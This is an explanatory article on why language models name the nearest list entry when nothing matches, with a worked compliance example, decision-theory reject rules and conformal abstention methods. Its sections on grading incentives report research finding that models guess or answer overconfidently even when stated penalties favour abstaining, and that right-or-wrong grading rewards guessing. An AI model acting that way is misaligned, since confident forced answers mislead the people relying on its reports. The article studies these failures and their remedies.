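# Getting language models to report that nothing on a list matches

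## What it means for nothing on a list to match

A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes a reply to the text a user gives it. One common use is matching, in which the user supplies an item and a list of possible matches, called the candidate list, and the model has to name the entry that corresponds to the item. For example, a compliance officer may want to know which of a company's security controls satisfies a legal requirement, and a data engineer may want to know which database entry a new record refers to. A software assistant has to find which of the tools it can call would carry out a request.

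Often no entry on the candidate list fits the item, and the correct answer is then "no match". Language models frequently name the nearest entry instead. This mistake is hard to spot because the output has the same form as a correct match, and it does the most damage when people use the check to find out what is missing. For example, someone who compares a law with a company's controls mainly wants a gap report, which lists the items for which the check found no match, with the evidence for each. If the model pairs a requirement with a control that is only similar, that requirement will be missing from the report.

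Matching an item to a list means finding the nearest entry and deciding whether any entry applies at all. Software can be good at finding the nearest entry and have no way to report that none applies. Lee (2026), in *Selection Is Retrieval, Abstention Is Not*, tested a program that ranks a device's 70 actions by how closely their descriptions resemble the wording of a user's request, and always returns the top-ranked action. The test included 150 requests that the assistant should have passed to a server because no single action on the device could handle them. The program assigned 134 of them to a local action. When Lee added a separate step to decide whether a request belonged to the device's catalogue of actions, the number fell to 12.

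### Four verdicts that look alike

An item is present if the list has at least one correct entry for it, and absent if the list has none. "No match" is the right verdict only for absent items. In practice, the label is often also used when the model cannot tell, when the model was never given the right entry, or when an entry fits only in part.

"No match" is a claim about a list, and the missing item may still exist elsewhere. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Learn to Not Link*, give the example of a 1996 news report by a journalist named Peter Blackburn. Wikipedia's candidates were a bishop, a politician and a badminton player of that name, so the journalist had no match, though he existed. *Machine Knowledge* (2020), a survey of large databases of facts, recommends against assuming that a statement is false just because it is missing from such a database. A no-match verdict therefore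 means little without the name of the list. Mapping Commons' *Class: NoTermFound*, part of a standard for recording matches between vocabularies, provides a code for this verdict, which users should record together with the source that lacked the term.

"I don't know" is a claim about the model's own information. Someone who works out that a sum comes to 12 and finds no 12 among the options knows the answer and can confidently reject the options, while someone who cannot do the sum has no grounds for rejecting them. Both may decline to choose, and researchers call both replies abstention, which means not giving a substantive answer, for whatever reason.

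In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) changed only the instruction, telling models to abstain either if unsure or if no listed option was valid. They gave the models multiple-choice mathematics questions with the correct option removed. For each model, they looked at the questions it had answered correctly in every run with that option in place, so it probably knew the answers. Google's Gemini-3.0-Flash still picked one of the remaining options for 32.5% of these questions when told to abstain if unsure, but for 9.1% when told to abstain if no listed option was valid. All six models in the comparison did better with the instruction about the options, though some improved only modestly. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, for example, went from 20.8% to 15.5%.

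Models are also poor at reporting which verdict applies. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models true-or-false logic problems, each with a definite answer, and added "Unknown" as a third choice. The models chose it about a third of the time. The researchers then asked whether the model had been unable to solve the problem or the problem had no answer. In 94.6% to 100% of cases, the models chose the second explanation, which was always wrong. When the researchers removed "Unknown", the models got about 66% of the same problems right. Since guessing would give 50%, this suggests that the models could solve perhaps a third of them.

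Human auditors can also fail to separate a negative finding from a lack of information. In the assessment procedures that Ross and Pillitteri (2024) wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information*, a finding of "other than satisfied" may mean that there is a problem with a requirement, or that the assessor could not obtain enough information to decide. A count of gaps that includes all such findings will therefore include some undecided cases. Some data formats avoid this problem by using separate codes. Wikimedia's *rest data format differences* describes one code for a value that cannot exist and another for a value that nobody knows.

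When a list is long, the model may never see most of its entries. Systems that link names in text to database entries usually work in two steps, as Sevgili, Shelmanov and colleagues describe in *Neural Entity Linking* (2020). A quick search produces a shortlist, and a second component ranks the entries on it. If the search misses the right entry, the ranking step cannot recover it. In Lee's test, when users phrased a request in words unlike those of the catalogue, the right action was among the top five results only 81.9% of the time, and among the top twenty 92.2% of the time. A model that rejected all of the top five could therefore be right about those five even though the catalogue contained a match. The model judges only the shortlist, but readers of a gap report care about the whole catalogue and need to know whether anyone searched it.

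Partial fit is the most awkward case because it needs a rule as well as a judgement. In *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) distinguish five ways two concepts can relate. The first can equal the second, be a subset of it, be a superset of it, overlap with it, or have no relationship to it. They note that many existing mappings record only that two entries are related.

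Even with these categories, the answer depends on the standard of comparison. NIST's *OSCAL Control Layer*, which documents a machine-readable format for security controls, compares the controls "Implement TLS" and "Implement TLS version 1.2 or above" (TLS is a protocol that encrypts internet traffic). Judged by wording, the shorter control is a subset of the longer one, which includes the same requirement and adds a minimum version. Judged by function, it is a superset, because four versions of TLS satisfy the shorter control and only two satisfy the longer. The answer also depends on which text is the requirement. If the law requires version 1.2 or above and the company's control only requires TLS, the company could comply with its own control while running version 1.0, so the match is partial at best. If the law only requires TLS and the company's control requires version 1.2 or above,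 the match is complete.

Whether partial matches count can change a coverage figure substantially, even when no model has made a mistake. Coverage is the share of requirements, risks or rules for which a match exists (true coverage) or for which a check reports one (reported coverage). *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) reports a comparison of the EU AI Act with 247 security controls for AI systems, drawn up by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The comparison found no gap for 50 controls, a partial gap for 112 and a full gap for 85. Coverage is therefore 20% if only complete matches count and 66% if partial ones count too. A gap can also exist without a fault in either document. For instance, the Act does not prescribe infrastructure security, so it would have no counterpart to controls for data centres.

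### Closed lists, open lists and three errors

Every item on a closed list has a match, but some items on an open list have none. The distinction is old in biometrics, where a system compares a fingerprint or an eye scan with those of enrolled people. Kuehlkamp and Bowyer (2018), in *Found a good match*, explain that in a closed-set search the system only has to identify which enrolled person it is scanning, whereas in an open-set search it must also determine whether the person is enrolled.

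A model matching items to an open list can make three errors. In a forced fit, it chooses an entry for an item that has no match on the list. In a missed match, it reports no match for an item that has one. It can also choose the wrong entry for an item that has a match, picking a distractor that may closely resemble the right entry. A forced fit and a wrong entry look identical in the output because both pair an item with an entry that doesn't fit it, but they need different repairs. A reviewer can correct a wrong entry by finding the right one elsewhere on the list. After a forced fit, somebody has to write a new control or accept the gap, because the list has no right entry.

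Two rates describe how well a model decides whether a match exists:

- The false match rate is the share of absent items for which the model chooses an entry.
- The false no-match rate is the share of present items for which the model reports no match.

Each rate has its own denominator. Biometric testing also separates them. *Mobile Contactless Palmprint Recognition* (2024), for example, computes one error rate over searches for people who are not enrolled and another over searches for people who are. The terms do not carry over exactly, because the palmprint test's second rate can also include cases where the right person ranks too low, and biometricians often use "false match rate" for comparing one scan with another. Wrong entries count in neither of the two rates defined here and must be counted separately.

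### A worked example

Suppose a company must meet 200 requirements. For 160 of them it has a control that fully satisfies the requirement, and for 40 it has none. A language model reads each requirement together with the complete list of controls and either names a control or reports no match.

| | Model names a control | Model reports no match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A satisfying control exists | 154 | 6 | 160 |
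| No satisfying control exists | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Total | 178 | 22 | 200 |

The model names a control for 178 of the 200 requirements, so reported coverage is 89%. Only 160 requirements have a matching control, so true coverage is 80%. The model reports no match for 6 of those 160, a false no-match rate of 3.75%, which most people would find tolerable. It names a control for 24 of the 40 requirements that have none, a false match rate of 60%.

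The company's managers will probably look first at the gap report, which has 22 entries. Sixteen are real gaps. The other six are missed matches, requirements that the company already meets, and a reviewer who follows them up will soon discover this. The remaining 24 real gaps are forced fits. They are listed among the 178 apparent successes, where nobody has a particular reason to look, so they are more likely than the missed matches to go unnoticed.

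The model was right about whether a match exists in 154 + 16 = 170 cases, or 85%. This is only five percentage points better than a program that names a control for every requirement without reading any of them. That program would be right 80% of the time but would find no gaps.

Overall accuracy conceals the problem because it is a weighted average, and present items usually carry most of the weight. If *p* is the share of present items, then

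accuracy = *p* × (1 − false no-match rate) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − false match rate).

In the example, accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9625 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.85. The same model would be about 93% accurate at a company where only 5% of the requirements lack a control, and about 68% accurate at one where half of them do. It misses 60% of the real gaps in every case, so accuracy figures from two companies, or two benchmarks, are little help in judging which model is better at finding gaps.

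The coverage figure can also be correct when the gap report is wrong. If the model had made six forced fits instead of 24, they would have cancelled out the six missed matches, and reported coverage would have been exactly 80%. The report would still have omitted six real gaps and listed six false ones. Analysts who know both error rates can correct the coverage figure, but the correction doesn't show which requirements the model got wrong. These figures also don't show whether the 154 matches name the right control. If 14 of them named the wrong one, reported coverage would stay the same.

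The same pattern occurs in real test results. Zhu and colleagues evaluated a 2023-era system on a collection of news articles in which some names had no database entry, a case specialists label NIL. The system was right for 79.58% of names overall but only 45.16% of names with no entry, so it wrongly matched about 55% of those.

A test without absent items cannot show any of this. With no absent items, the false match rate is zero divided by zero, so Kuehlkamp and Bowyer leave the corresponding rate out of their closed-set results. Closed tests are still common. Two of the older collections that Zhu and colleagues examined contained no absent items. On the 160 present requirements alone, the model in the example would score 96% for deciding whether a match exists, while the program that names a control every time would score 100%.

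Adding absent items to a test helps only if they really are absent. When Zhu and colleagues rechecked 300 supposedly unmatched names from the news collection, they found that about 10% had an entry. At that error rate, four of the 40 gaps in the example would actually have a match, and the false match rate could be anywhere from 56% to 67%. Forty items is also a small sample, so even with perfect labels, a 95% confidence interval around the 60% figure would run from roughly 45% to 74%.

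Several kinds of evidence help explain why models name an entry when nothing on the list matches, and how to prevent it. Decision theory can show when reporting no match is the better choice, given how harmful each error is, but not what any model does. Statistical methods can limit some error rates if their assumptions hold. Experiments that remove the right answer, or change which replies the model may give, come closest to isolating a cause because they hold everything else fixed. Benchmarks built from records, ontologies and tool catalogues show how often the errors occur on more realistic material, but those errors usually have several possible causes. Measurements inside a model can reveal whether it carries a signal that nothing matches even when it names an entry. Trials of new prompts and training methods test remedies directly. They need to report both how often the model names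 an entry when nothing matches and how often it misses a real match, since a model that always answered "no match" would never make the first error.

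## Decision theory: when declining costs less than choosing

Whether a model should name an entry or decline depends on how likely the entry is to be right and how much harm each mistake would do. In decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, each action has an expected loss, found by multiplying the harm of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. The best action is the one with the lowest expected loss.

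### Chow's rule

In papers published in 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow applied this calculation to pattern recognition, where a machine sorts inputs into classes. He added a reject option, which let the machine decline to assign a class, at a stated cost. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits his 1970 paper with the cost-based model that later researchers built on.

Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, an error costs *E* and a rejection costs *R*. If the most probable class has probability *p* of being right, accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *E*, while rejecting costs *R* whatever the truth is. The machine should therefore accept when

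(1 − *p*) × *E* < *R*, which is the same as 1 − *p* < *R* / *E*.

A classifier should accept the top class only if the probability of error is below the ratio of the rejection cost to the error cost. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the usual form of this rule, which sets the error cost to 1, calls the rejection cost *c*, and rejects when the top probability is at most 1 − *c*. If an error costs $50 to fix and a manual check costs $10, then *c* is 10/50, or 0.2, and the classifier should accept only classes with a probability above 80%.

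The machine doesn't need the exact probability, only which side of the threshold it falls on. For the same value of *c*, any probability above 0.8 leads to acceptance, so it makes no difference whether the probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96 (*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, 2020). In practice, though, the machine has only estimates. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow assumed complete knowledge of the probabilities, which is usually unavailable in real problems. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) reports that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimates are inaccurate, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes.

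A language model's confidence is an estimate, so a threshold of 80% works as intended only if the model is calibrated near that threshold, meaning that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Some statistical methods avoid relying on the stated confidence by setting the threshold from examples with known answers.

### Choosing, reporting no match, or asking a person

When Chow's machine rejects an input, it gives no answer. But in matching, "no match" is an answer and can be wrong, so it needs its own error penalty. A matching system can choose the best entry, report no match, or refer the item to a person.

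Let *p* be the probability that the best entry is right and *q* the probability that no entry is. Suppose a false match costs 10, a missed match costs 4 and a referral costs 3, in hours of work, say. For simplicity, suppose also that choosing the wrong entry when a right one exists costs 10, and that the person always finds the correct answer. The expected costs are then:

- 10 × (1 − *p*) for choosing the best entry
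- 4 × (1 − *q*) for reporting no match
- 3 for referring the item.

Chow's reasoning now gives two thresholds. Choosing the entry is better than a referral when *p* is above 1 − 3/10, or 70%. Reporting no match is better than a referral when *q* is above 1 − 3/4, or 25%. The second threshold is so low because a missed match is barely worse than a referral. That can be realistic for a gap report, since a reviewer who follows up a false gap will probably find the control.

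In other tasks, missing a match can be a serious error. If a model is adding customer records to a database and wrongly reports no match, an existing customer gets a duplicate record. If that mistake carried a penalty of 30, the model would have to be 90% sure that no record matched before saying so. The confidence required therefore depends on how bad each error would be, which whoever sets up the check has to decide.

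### Ambiguity and novelty

The top entry can have a low probability either because another entry is almost as likely or because "none" is more likely. For one item, two entries might have probabilities of 0.48 and 0.47, leaving 0.05 for "none". For another, the best entry might have a probability of 0.30, a second entry 0.10, and "none" 0.60. With a 70% threshold, Chow's original rule would reject both items without distinguishing between them.

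The three-action version treats the two items differently. For the first item, choosing costs 5.2, reporting no match costs 3.8 and a referral costs 3, so a person should decide. This is rejection for ambiguity, because an entry very probably fits but the model can't determine which one. For the second item, reporting no match has the lowest cost, 1.6. This is rejection for novelty, because the item probably lies outside the list. A reviewer can settle the first case by reading two entries, whereas the second may require a new control. A gap report that includes both kinds will list as gaps some requirements that almost certainly have a control.

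A tie is harmless when two controls each fully satisfy a requirement, because either is a correct match. But a system whose probabilities must add up to 1 may give each about 0.5, and a 70% threshold would then reject the item despite its two good matches. Asking about each entry separately avoids this problem.

To detect novelty, a system needs an estimate of *q*. Sevgili and colleagues describe two ways to get one in systems that link names to database entries. Some systems use a separate function to identify names with no entry, and others add a "NIL" entry to the list and score it against the other entries. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that first tests whether an item belongs to any class already seen in the data. The method then produces a set of likely classes and, if necessary, adds a "joker" that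 stands for all unseen classes.

### Fewer answers, fewer errors

People often find it hard to assign penalties to referrals and errors. In selective classification, the user instead sets a target for the error rate or for the share of cases the system answers. Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener developed the theory in 2010. A selective classifier has one part that predicts a class and another that decides whether to release the prediction.

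If a model's best answers to five items have error probabilities of 2%, 4%, 10%, 30% and 60%, answering all five produces 1.06 errors on average, an error rate of 21%. Withholding the riskiest answer reduces the expected error rate among the remaining four to 11.5%. Withholding the two riskiest reduces it to about 5%, and withholding the three riskiest reduces it to 3%. Whatever share of items the system answers, it does best by withholding its riskiest answers, so ranking the answers correctly by risk matters more than estimating the exact probabilities.

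The first withheld answer removes 0.6 expected errors, the second 0.3 and the third only 0.1. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) derives the general rule from Chow's work: the slope of the curve relating errors to rejections equals the rejection threshold. A system that already rejects everything with an error probability above 10% will therefore avoid at most about one error for every ten further items it sends to a person.

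For matching, an error rate calculated only on answered cases can be misleading. In the earlier example of 200 requirements, a system that declined to answer for all 40 requirements without a control would have a false match rate of zero, but it would not have identified any of those 40 as gaps. If the purpose is to find out what is missing, "no match" has to count as an answer with its own error rate.

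### How leaving out "none" changes the decision

Many systems score the entries on a list and then rescale the scores so that they add up to 1. This is called normalisation, and it is harmless if one of the entries must be right. On an open list, it removes the probability that none is. If the true probability of "none" is *q*, each entry's probability *p* becomes

*p* / (1 − *q*).

In the example with true probabilities of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.60, the two entries share 0.40 between them. After normalisation the best entry has 0.30/0.40 = 0.75 and the other has 0.10/0.40 = 0.25. With the same costs as before, the best action changes:

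| Action | With "none" included | With "none" left out |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best entry | 10 × 0.70 = 7.0 | 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 |
| Report no match | 4 × 0.40 = 1.6 | 4 × 1.00 = 4.0 |
| Refer to a person | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Cheapest action | Report no match | Choose the best entry |

The system follows the rule perfectly but still makes a poor decision. It calculates an expected cost of 2.5 for its choice, but the true expected cost is 7, more than four times that of reporting no match. Any cost below 12 for a wrong entry leads to the same two decisions, so it doesn't have to equal the cost of a false match.

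A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem either. The normalised figures of 0.75 and 0.25 only show that the first entry is three times as likely as the second. They would be the same for an item whose true probabilities were 0.75 and 0.25, which is certain to have a match, and for one whose true probabilities were 0.0075 and 0.0025, which almost certainly has none. With an 80% threshold, the system would refer both items to a person, including the one with a 99% chance of having no match. With a 70% threshold, it would name an entry for both.

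Softmax, the usual formula for normalising a neural network's scores, discards the same information. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Scores of 9 and 7.9 give the same probabilities as scores of 2 and 0.9, about 0.75 and 0.25, even if the higher pair came from two good fits and the lower pair from two bad ones.

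The same thing may happen in a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, found that the model's true-or-false answers behaved as if a third option, "uncertain", had been removed, so that an inferred 40% for "true" appeared as 63%. Porcedda inferred this from the outputs, and the model may not work this way internally.

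Restoring "none" to the list corrects the calculation, but someone must still define "none". It may mean only that nothing on a shortlist fits, in which case the full catalogue may still contain a match that the search missed. Suppose the search finds 81.9% of the right entries, as it did for unfamiliar wording in Lee's test, and 20% of the items have no match in the catalogue. Even a perfect judge of the shortlist would answer "none" for those 20% and for another 14.5% whose match the search missed, so only 58% of its "none" answers would be real gaps in the catalogue.

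### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Decision theory also offers an explanation of why models guess in the first place. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that common tests give models a reason to guess. "Hallucination" here means a plausible falsehood, and most of the authors work at OpenAI. Their argument about grading has five premises:

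1. A right-or-wrong grader gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other reply, including "I don't know".
2. Every question has at least one correct answer other than "I don't know".
3. The model doesn't know which answer is correct, but there are only finitely many plausible ones, so at least one has a probability above zero.
4. Most influential tests use right-or-wrong grading.
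5. Developers select data, training methods and models that raise scores on these tests.

The first three premises imply that guessing always beats abstaining, because a guess has an expected score above zero, however small, and "I don't know" scores zero. Together with the last two premises, this implies that development favours models that guess.

The mathematical step is trivial, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so the argument depends on the premises about practice. To support the fourth premise, they examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth used a ten-point scale on which an honest "I don't know" could score lower than a helpful reply containing factual errors. They present the fifth premise as a description of the industry and don't test it by training models under different grading rules.

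*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of their paper, compares two models on 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined to answer the rest. A developer judging by accuracy alone would choose o4-mini. If each correct answer earned one point and each error lost one, o4-mini would score about −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini about −5.

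The remedy that they propose is to state a penalty for errors in the question. For a chosen confidence threshold *t*, a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and an error loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. An answer with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The 2025 version gives 2 points for 75%, but the formula gives 3, and the 2026 version has the correct figure.) This is Chow's rule again. Compared with a correct answer, abstaining loses 1 point and an error loses 1/(1 − *t*), so the ratio of the two costs is 1 − *t*.

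Matching differs from ordinary question answering because "no match" can be the correct answer. If the grader accepts it for absent items, it isn't an abstention, and the proof that guessing is always better than abstaining doesn't apply to it. Under right-or-wrong grading, the model should give the most probable answer, which is "no match" in the example with probabilities of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.60. Some tests already work this way, including one of social bias, mentioned by Kalai and colleagues, in which "I don't know" is the listed answer to many questions.

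This only helps if the test contains absent items, and their share affects which answer scores better. Suppose 20% of items are absent, and a model sees evidence that is six times as likely for an absent item as for a present one. The odds that the item is absent are 6 × 20/80, or 1.5 to 1, which gives the 60% in the example. If only 5% of items are absent, the same evidence gives a probability of 24%. The best entry's probability rises from 30% to 57%, so naming it now scores better on average. If the test has no absent items, "no match" is always wrong, and developers who optimise for the test will train the model not to say it.

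Right-or-wrong grading treats every error alike, so it doesn't reflect the user's costs even after items with no match on the list are added. If the best entry has a probability of 0.60, another has 0.10 and "none" has 0.30, naming the best entry gives the highest expected score. But if naming a wrong entry costs 10, wrongly reporting no match costs 4 and a referral costs 3, naming the best entry has an expected cost of 4, compared with 2.8 for reporting no match. Right-or-wrong grading also gives no credit for a referral, even when the user would want one.

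### Objections and replies

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the explanation based on incentives. They argue that a language model only continues patterns in text, so its probabilities reflect how common a phrase is rather than whether a statement is true. On this view, better incentives can't bring out a model's knowledge of its own uncertainty, because it has none. Training might teach it to write "I don't know", but only as another pattern of text. They conclude that reliable abstention requires an external system that checks each claim against a structured set of facts.

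They are right that incentives can't supply missing information. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses a scoring rule equivalent to that of Kalai and colleagues, likewise says that the rule rewards abstaining at the right time but doesn't ensure that the model can judge its chance of being correct. The stronger claim, that models have no usable information about their uncertainty, conflicts with other evidence. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites findings that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. The objection is also weaker for matching, where the model is given the item and the entries and doesn't have to recall a fact about the world. An external checker would be of limited use there because it would already need information about which items have a match.

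Another objection is that tests are only one source of the incentive to guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to training on human preferences, in which people compare replies and often prefer confident, fluent ones. A model trained this way could learn to guess even if every published test penalised errors. This doesn't contradict the argument of Kalai and colleagues, but it means that changing the tests may not be enough.

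In practice, models often answer even when the stated penalties favor refusing. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, gave six models from 2024 multiple-choice questions and told them how each reply would be scored. In one condition a wrong answer lost a point, while a correct answer or a refusal scored zero, so answering could never help. The models still refused only 6% to 42% of the time on difficult science questions. They refused 93% to 99% of the time when given a pure gamble with the same payoffs instead of a question. They could work out when a bet was bad, but mostly failed to do so while also answering a question.

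Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested 11 models on mathematics, medicine and science questions, with stated penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100 points for wrong answers. At 100 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. Whatever the penalty, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and gave wrong answers more than 10% of the time. The researchers attribute this to training that rewards any answer over none, which agrees with the incentive argument. If so, stating a penalty won't fix the problem, and training would have to reward abstention.

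Kalai and colleagues got a somewhat different result in 2026. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on short factual questions and told them how much credit they would get for abstaining. All four abstained more as the stakes rose. The results may differ because these models are newer or because the questions were factual. A model may more easily notice that it doesn't know an obscure date than that its solution to a problem is wrong. All four were still overconfident. At stakes equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 points, each would have scored higher by never answering.

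The same study tested whether the choice of score affects which methods look worthwhile. The researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This lowered GPT-5's ordinary accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, but raised its score with a stated one-point penalty from 0.18 to 0.30. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have discarded a method that reduced errors. This supports the claim that grading can hold back improvements, though it can't show how much of the guessing in existing models comes from past grading.

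Wu and colleagues tried a remedy that may be the most useful result for someone setting up a matching check. They split the task into separate requests, so that the model answers the question, estimates the chance that the answer is right, and then decides whether to give it. On the science questions, with one point for a correct answer and a loss of eight for an error, this raised the average score from −3.47 to −1.31, still below the zero that refusing every question would have scored. When the penalty for errors was small, splitting the task made the models slightly too cautious and lowered their scores. The last step is simple arithmetic that ordinary software can do, but the software would still need sound probabilities from the model, including one for "none".

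## Statistical guarantees: conformal abstention and its limits

Conformal methods use labeled examples to set a threshold on any score, even if the model's probabilities are unreliable. A counting argument shows that this threshold limits how often a particular kind of error occurs, and the kind of error matters a great deal for matching.

### From a score to a guarantee

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a set of possible answers that includes the right one at a stated rate. Suppose a data engineer wants sets that contain the right database entry for 90% of records. She starts with a calibration set of 99 records whose correct entries she knows. For each record, she notes the model's nonconformity score for the correct entry, which is higher when the entry looks like a worse fit. A common score is 1 minus the probability the model gave the entry. She sorts the 99 scores and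 takes the 90th smallest as her threshold. For a new record, the set contains every entry that scores at or below the threshold. With this score and a threshold of 0.7, the set contains every entry with a probability of at least 0.3.

The containment guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration records and the new record is equally likely. Drawing all the records at random from the same source ensures this. With 99 calibration records, the score of the new record's correct entry is equally likely to take any rank from 1st to 100th. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and when it is, the set includes the correct entry. With *n* calibration records and a permitted error rate of α, the threshold is the score at position (1 − α) × (*n* + 1), rounded up. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, although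 a poor model will produce larger and less useful sets.

If every calibration item has a match, the guarantee applies only to new items that have one. An item without a match will get either a set of wrong entries or an empty set, and the guarantee includes no error rate for either result. The engineer could add "none" to the list and include items without a match in the calibration set, but the guarantee would still be an average over both kinds of item. If 20% of items have no match, the sets can meet a 90% target exactly by including the right entry for every item that has one and "none" for only half of the rest, since 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

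### Abstaining when sampled answers disagree

Users often want one answer instead of a set. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, describe a system that either gives a single answer or abstains. In their experiments it works as follows:

1. The model answers the question once without randomness, and then ten more times with some randomness.
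2. The model judges how many of the ten extra answers agree with the original one. This number is the confidence score.
3. The system gives the original answer if the score reaches a threshold, and otherwise abstains.

The threshold comes from a calibration set of questions with known answers. An error here means that the system answers and is wrong. Abstaining never counts as an error, so raising the threshold can only remove errors. The researchers choose the lowest threshold at which

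(errors in the calibration set + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α.

With 99 calibration questions and a 10% limit, the system may answer at most nine of them wrongly. The calculation counts the new question as a possible tenth error, which makes ten errors in 100 questions. If the questions are exchangeable, the probability that the system answers a new question wrongly is at most 10%, averaged over all possible calibration sets.

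They tested this with Google's Gemini Pro on 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 4,000 puzzles from Temporal Sequences, which ask when a person could have visited a place. On the puzzles, with a 10% limit and 3,200 calibration questions, the system abstained 11% to 12% of the time when it used agreement as its score, and 22% of the time when it used the probability the model had assigned to its answer. It answered 6.5% to 8.4% of all questions wrongly. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, the two types of score performed about equally well. The names of list entries are usually short too, so the probability score, which takes less computation, may be good enough for matching.

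The error figures for the puzzles also depend on an automatic grader. A manual check of 100 answers found four grading mistakes, and the researchers calculate that the true error rate could be up to five percentage points higher than measured.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues acknowledge that agreement can't reveal an error the model makes consistently. This is a serious weakness for matching, because when an item has no match but the list contains one very similar distractor, the model may choose that distractor all eleven times.

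### Limiting errors among the answers given

The 10% limit counts wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system didn't answer. A system that answered 20% of questions and got half of them wrong would still meet the limit. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* that it is more useful to know how often the system is right when it answers. Their method provides two guarantees.

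The participation guarantee concerns the share of questions the model answers, which the user chooses. For a share of 50% and 999 calibration questions, the threshold is the 500th lowest uncertainty score. If no scores are tied, a new question that is exchangeable with the calibration questions has a 50% chance of scoring at or below the threshold. Setting the threshold doesn't require any correct answers.

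The conditional-correctness guarantee is a lower limit on the probability that an answer is right, given that the system answers. It uses Bayes' rule:

P(right, given answered) = P(answered, given right) × P(right) / P(answered).

Suppose the model is right on 599 of the 999 calibration questions, and 450 of those are among the 500 that the system would answer. When the model is right, the system answers with probability at least 450/600, or 0.75. The model is right about 60% of the time, and the system answers at most 50.1% of the time, so the lower limit on accuracy among answered questions is 0.75 × 0.60 / 0.501, or about 0.90. Dividing 450 by 500 gives the same result. However, the calculation treats accuracy on the calibration set as the model's true accuracy. The two are equal only on average, so a small calibration set can give a limit that is too high.

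To get a high limit, the system has to give right answers lower uncertainty scores than wrong ones. The "geometry" in the title refers to measurements of the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next. These measurements cover how much the blocks thought to store factual knowledge contribute to the states, how far they turn a state's direction, and how closely that direction resembles those typical of correct answers. A small separate program learns to combine these measurements with the model's own probabilities.

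Xu and colleagues tested three small open models on six datasets of factual, scientific, mathematical and commonsense questions. On average, 75.0% of the answers the system gave were right, the best result among the methods they compared. This is still too low for most compliance work, even though the guarantee is valid.

The improvement also varied by test. With Google's Gemma-3-4B on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, a randomly chosen right answer had an 86% chance of getting a lower uncertainty score than a wrong one, compared with 60% when the score used only the model's probabilities. On CommonsenseQA, which is multiple-choice and therefore the closest of the six tests to list matching, the figures were 72% and 71%. The method needs access to the model's hidden states, which users of commercial models usually don't have.

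### Limiting the false match rate with 99 absent items

Both of these methods count a forced fit the same as any other wrong answer. To limit the false match rate itself, an analyst can calibrate only on absent items, those with no match on the list. The technique comes from *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021), which tests whether a new item is an outlier compared with a reference set of ordinary items. For matching, the absent items are the reference set, and a new item probably has a match if its best entry scores unusually well compared with theirs.

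Suppose the analyst has 99 items that are certainly absent. She runs the complete check on each, including any search step, and records the score of the best entry, with higher scores meaning a better fit. For a new item, she counts how many of the 99 scored at least as high and calculates a p-value:

*p* = (1 + number of absent items that scored as high) / (99 + 1).

She accepts the match only if *p* is at most 0.05, meaning that at most four of the 99 scored at least as high. If the new item is also absent and is exchangeable with the others, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 100. It has a 5% chance of landing in the top five, so the false match rate is at most 5% on average. In the earlier example, the model named a control for 24 of the 40 requirements that had none. With this rule, the expected number would be at most two.

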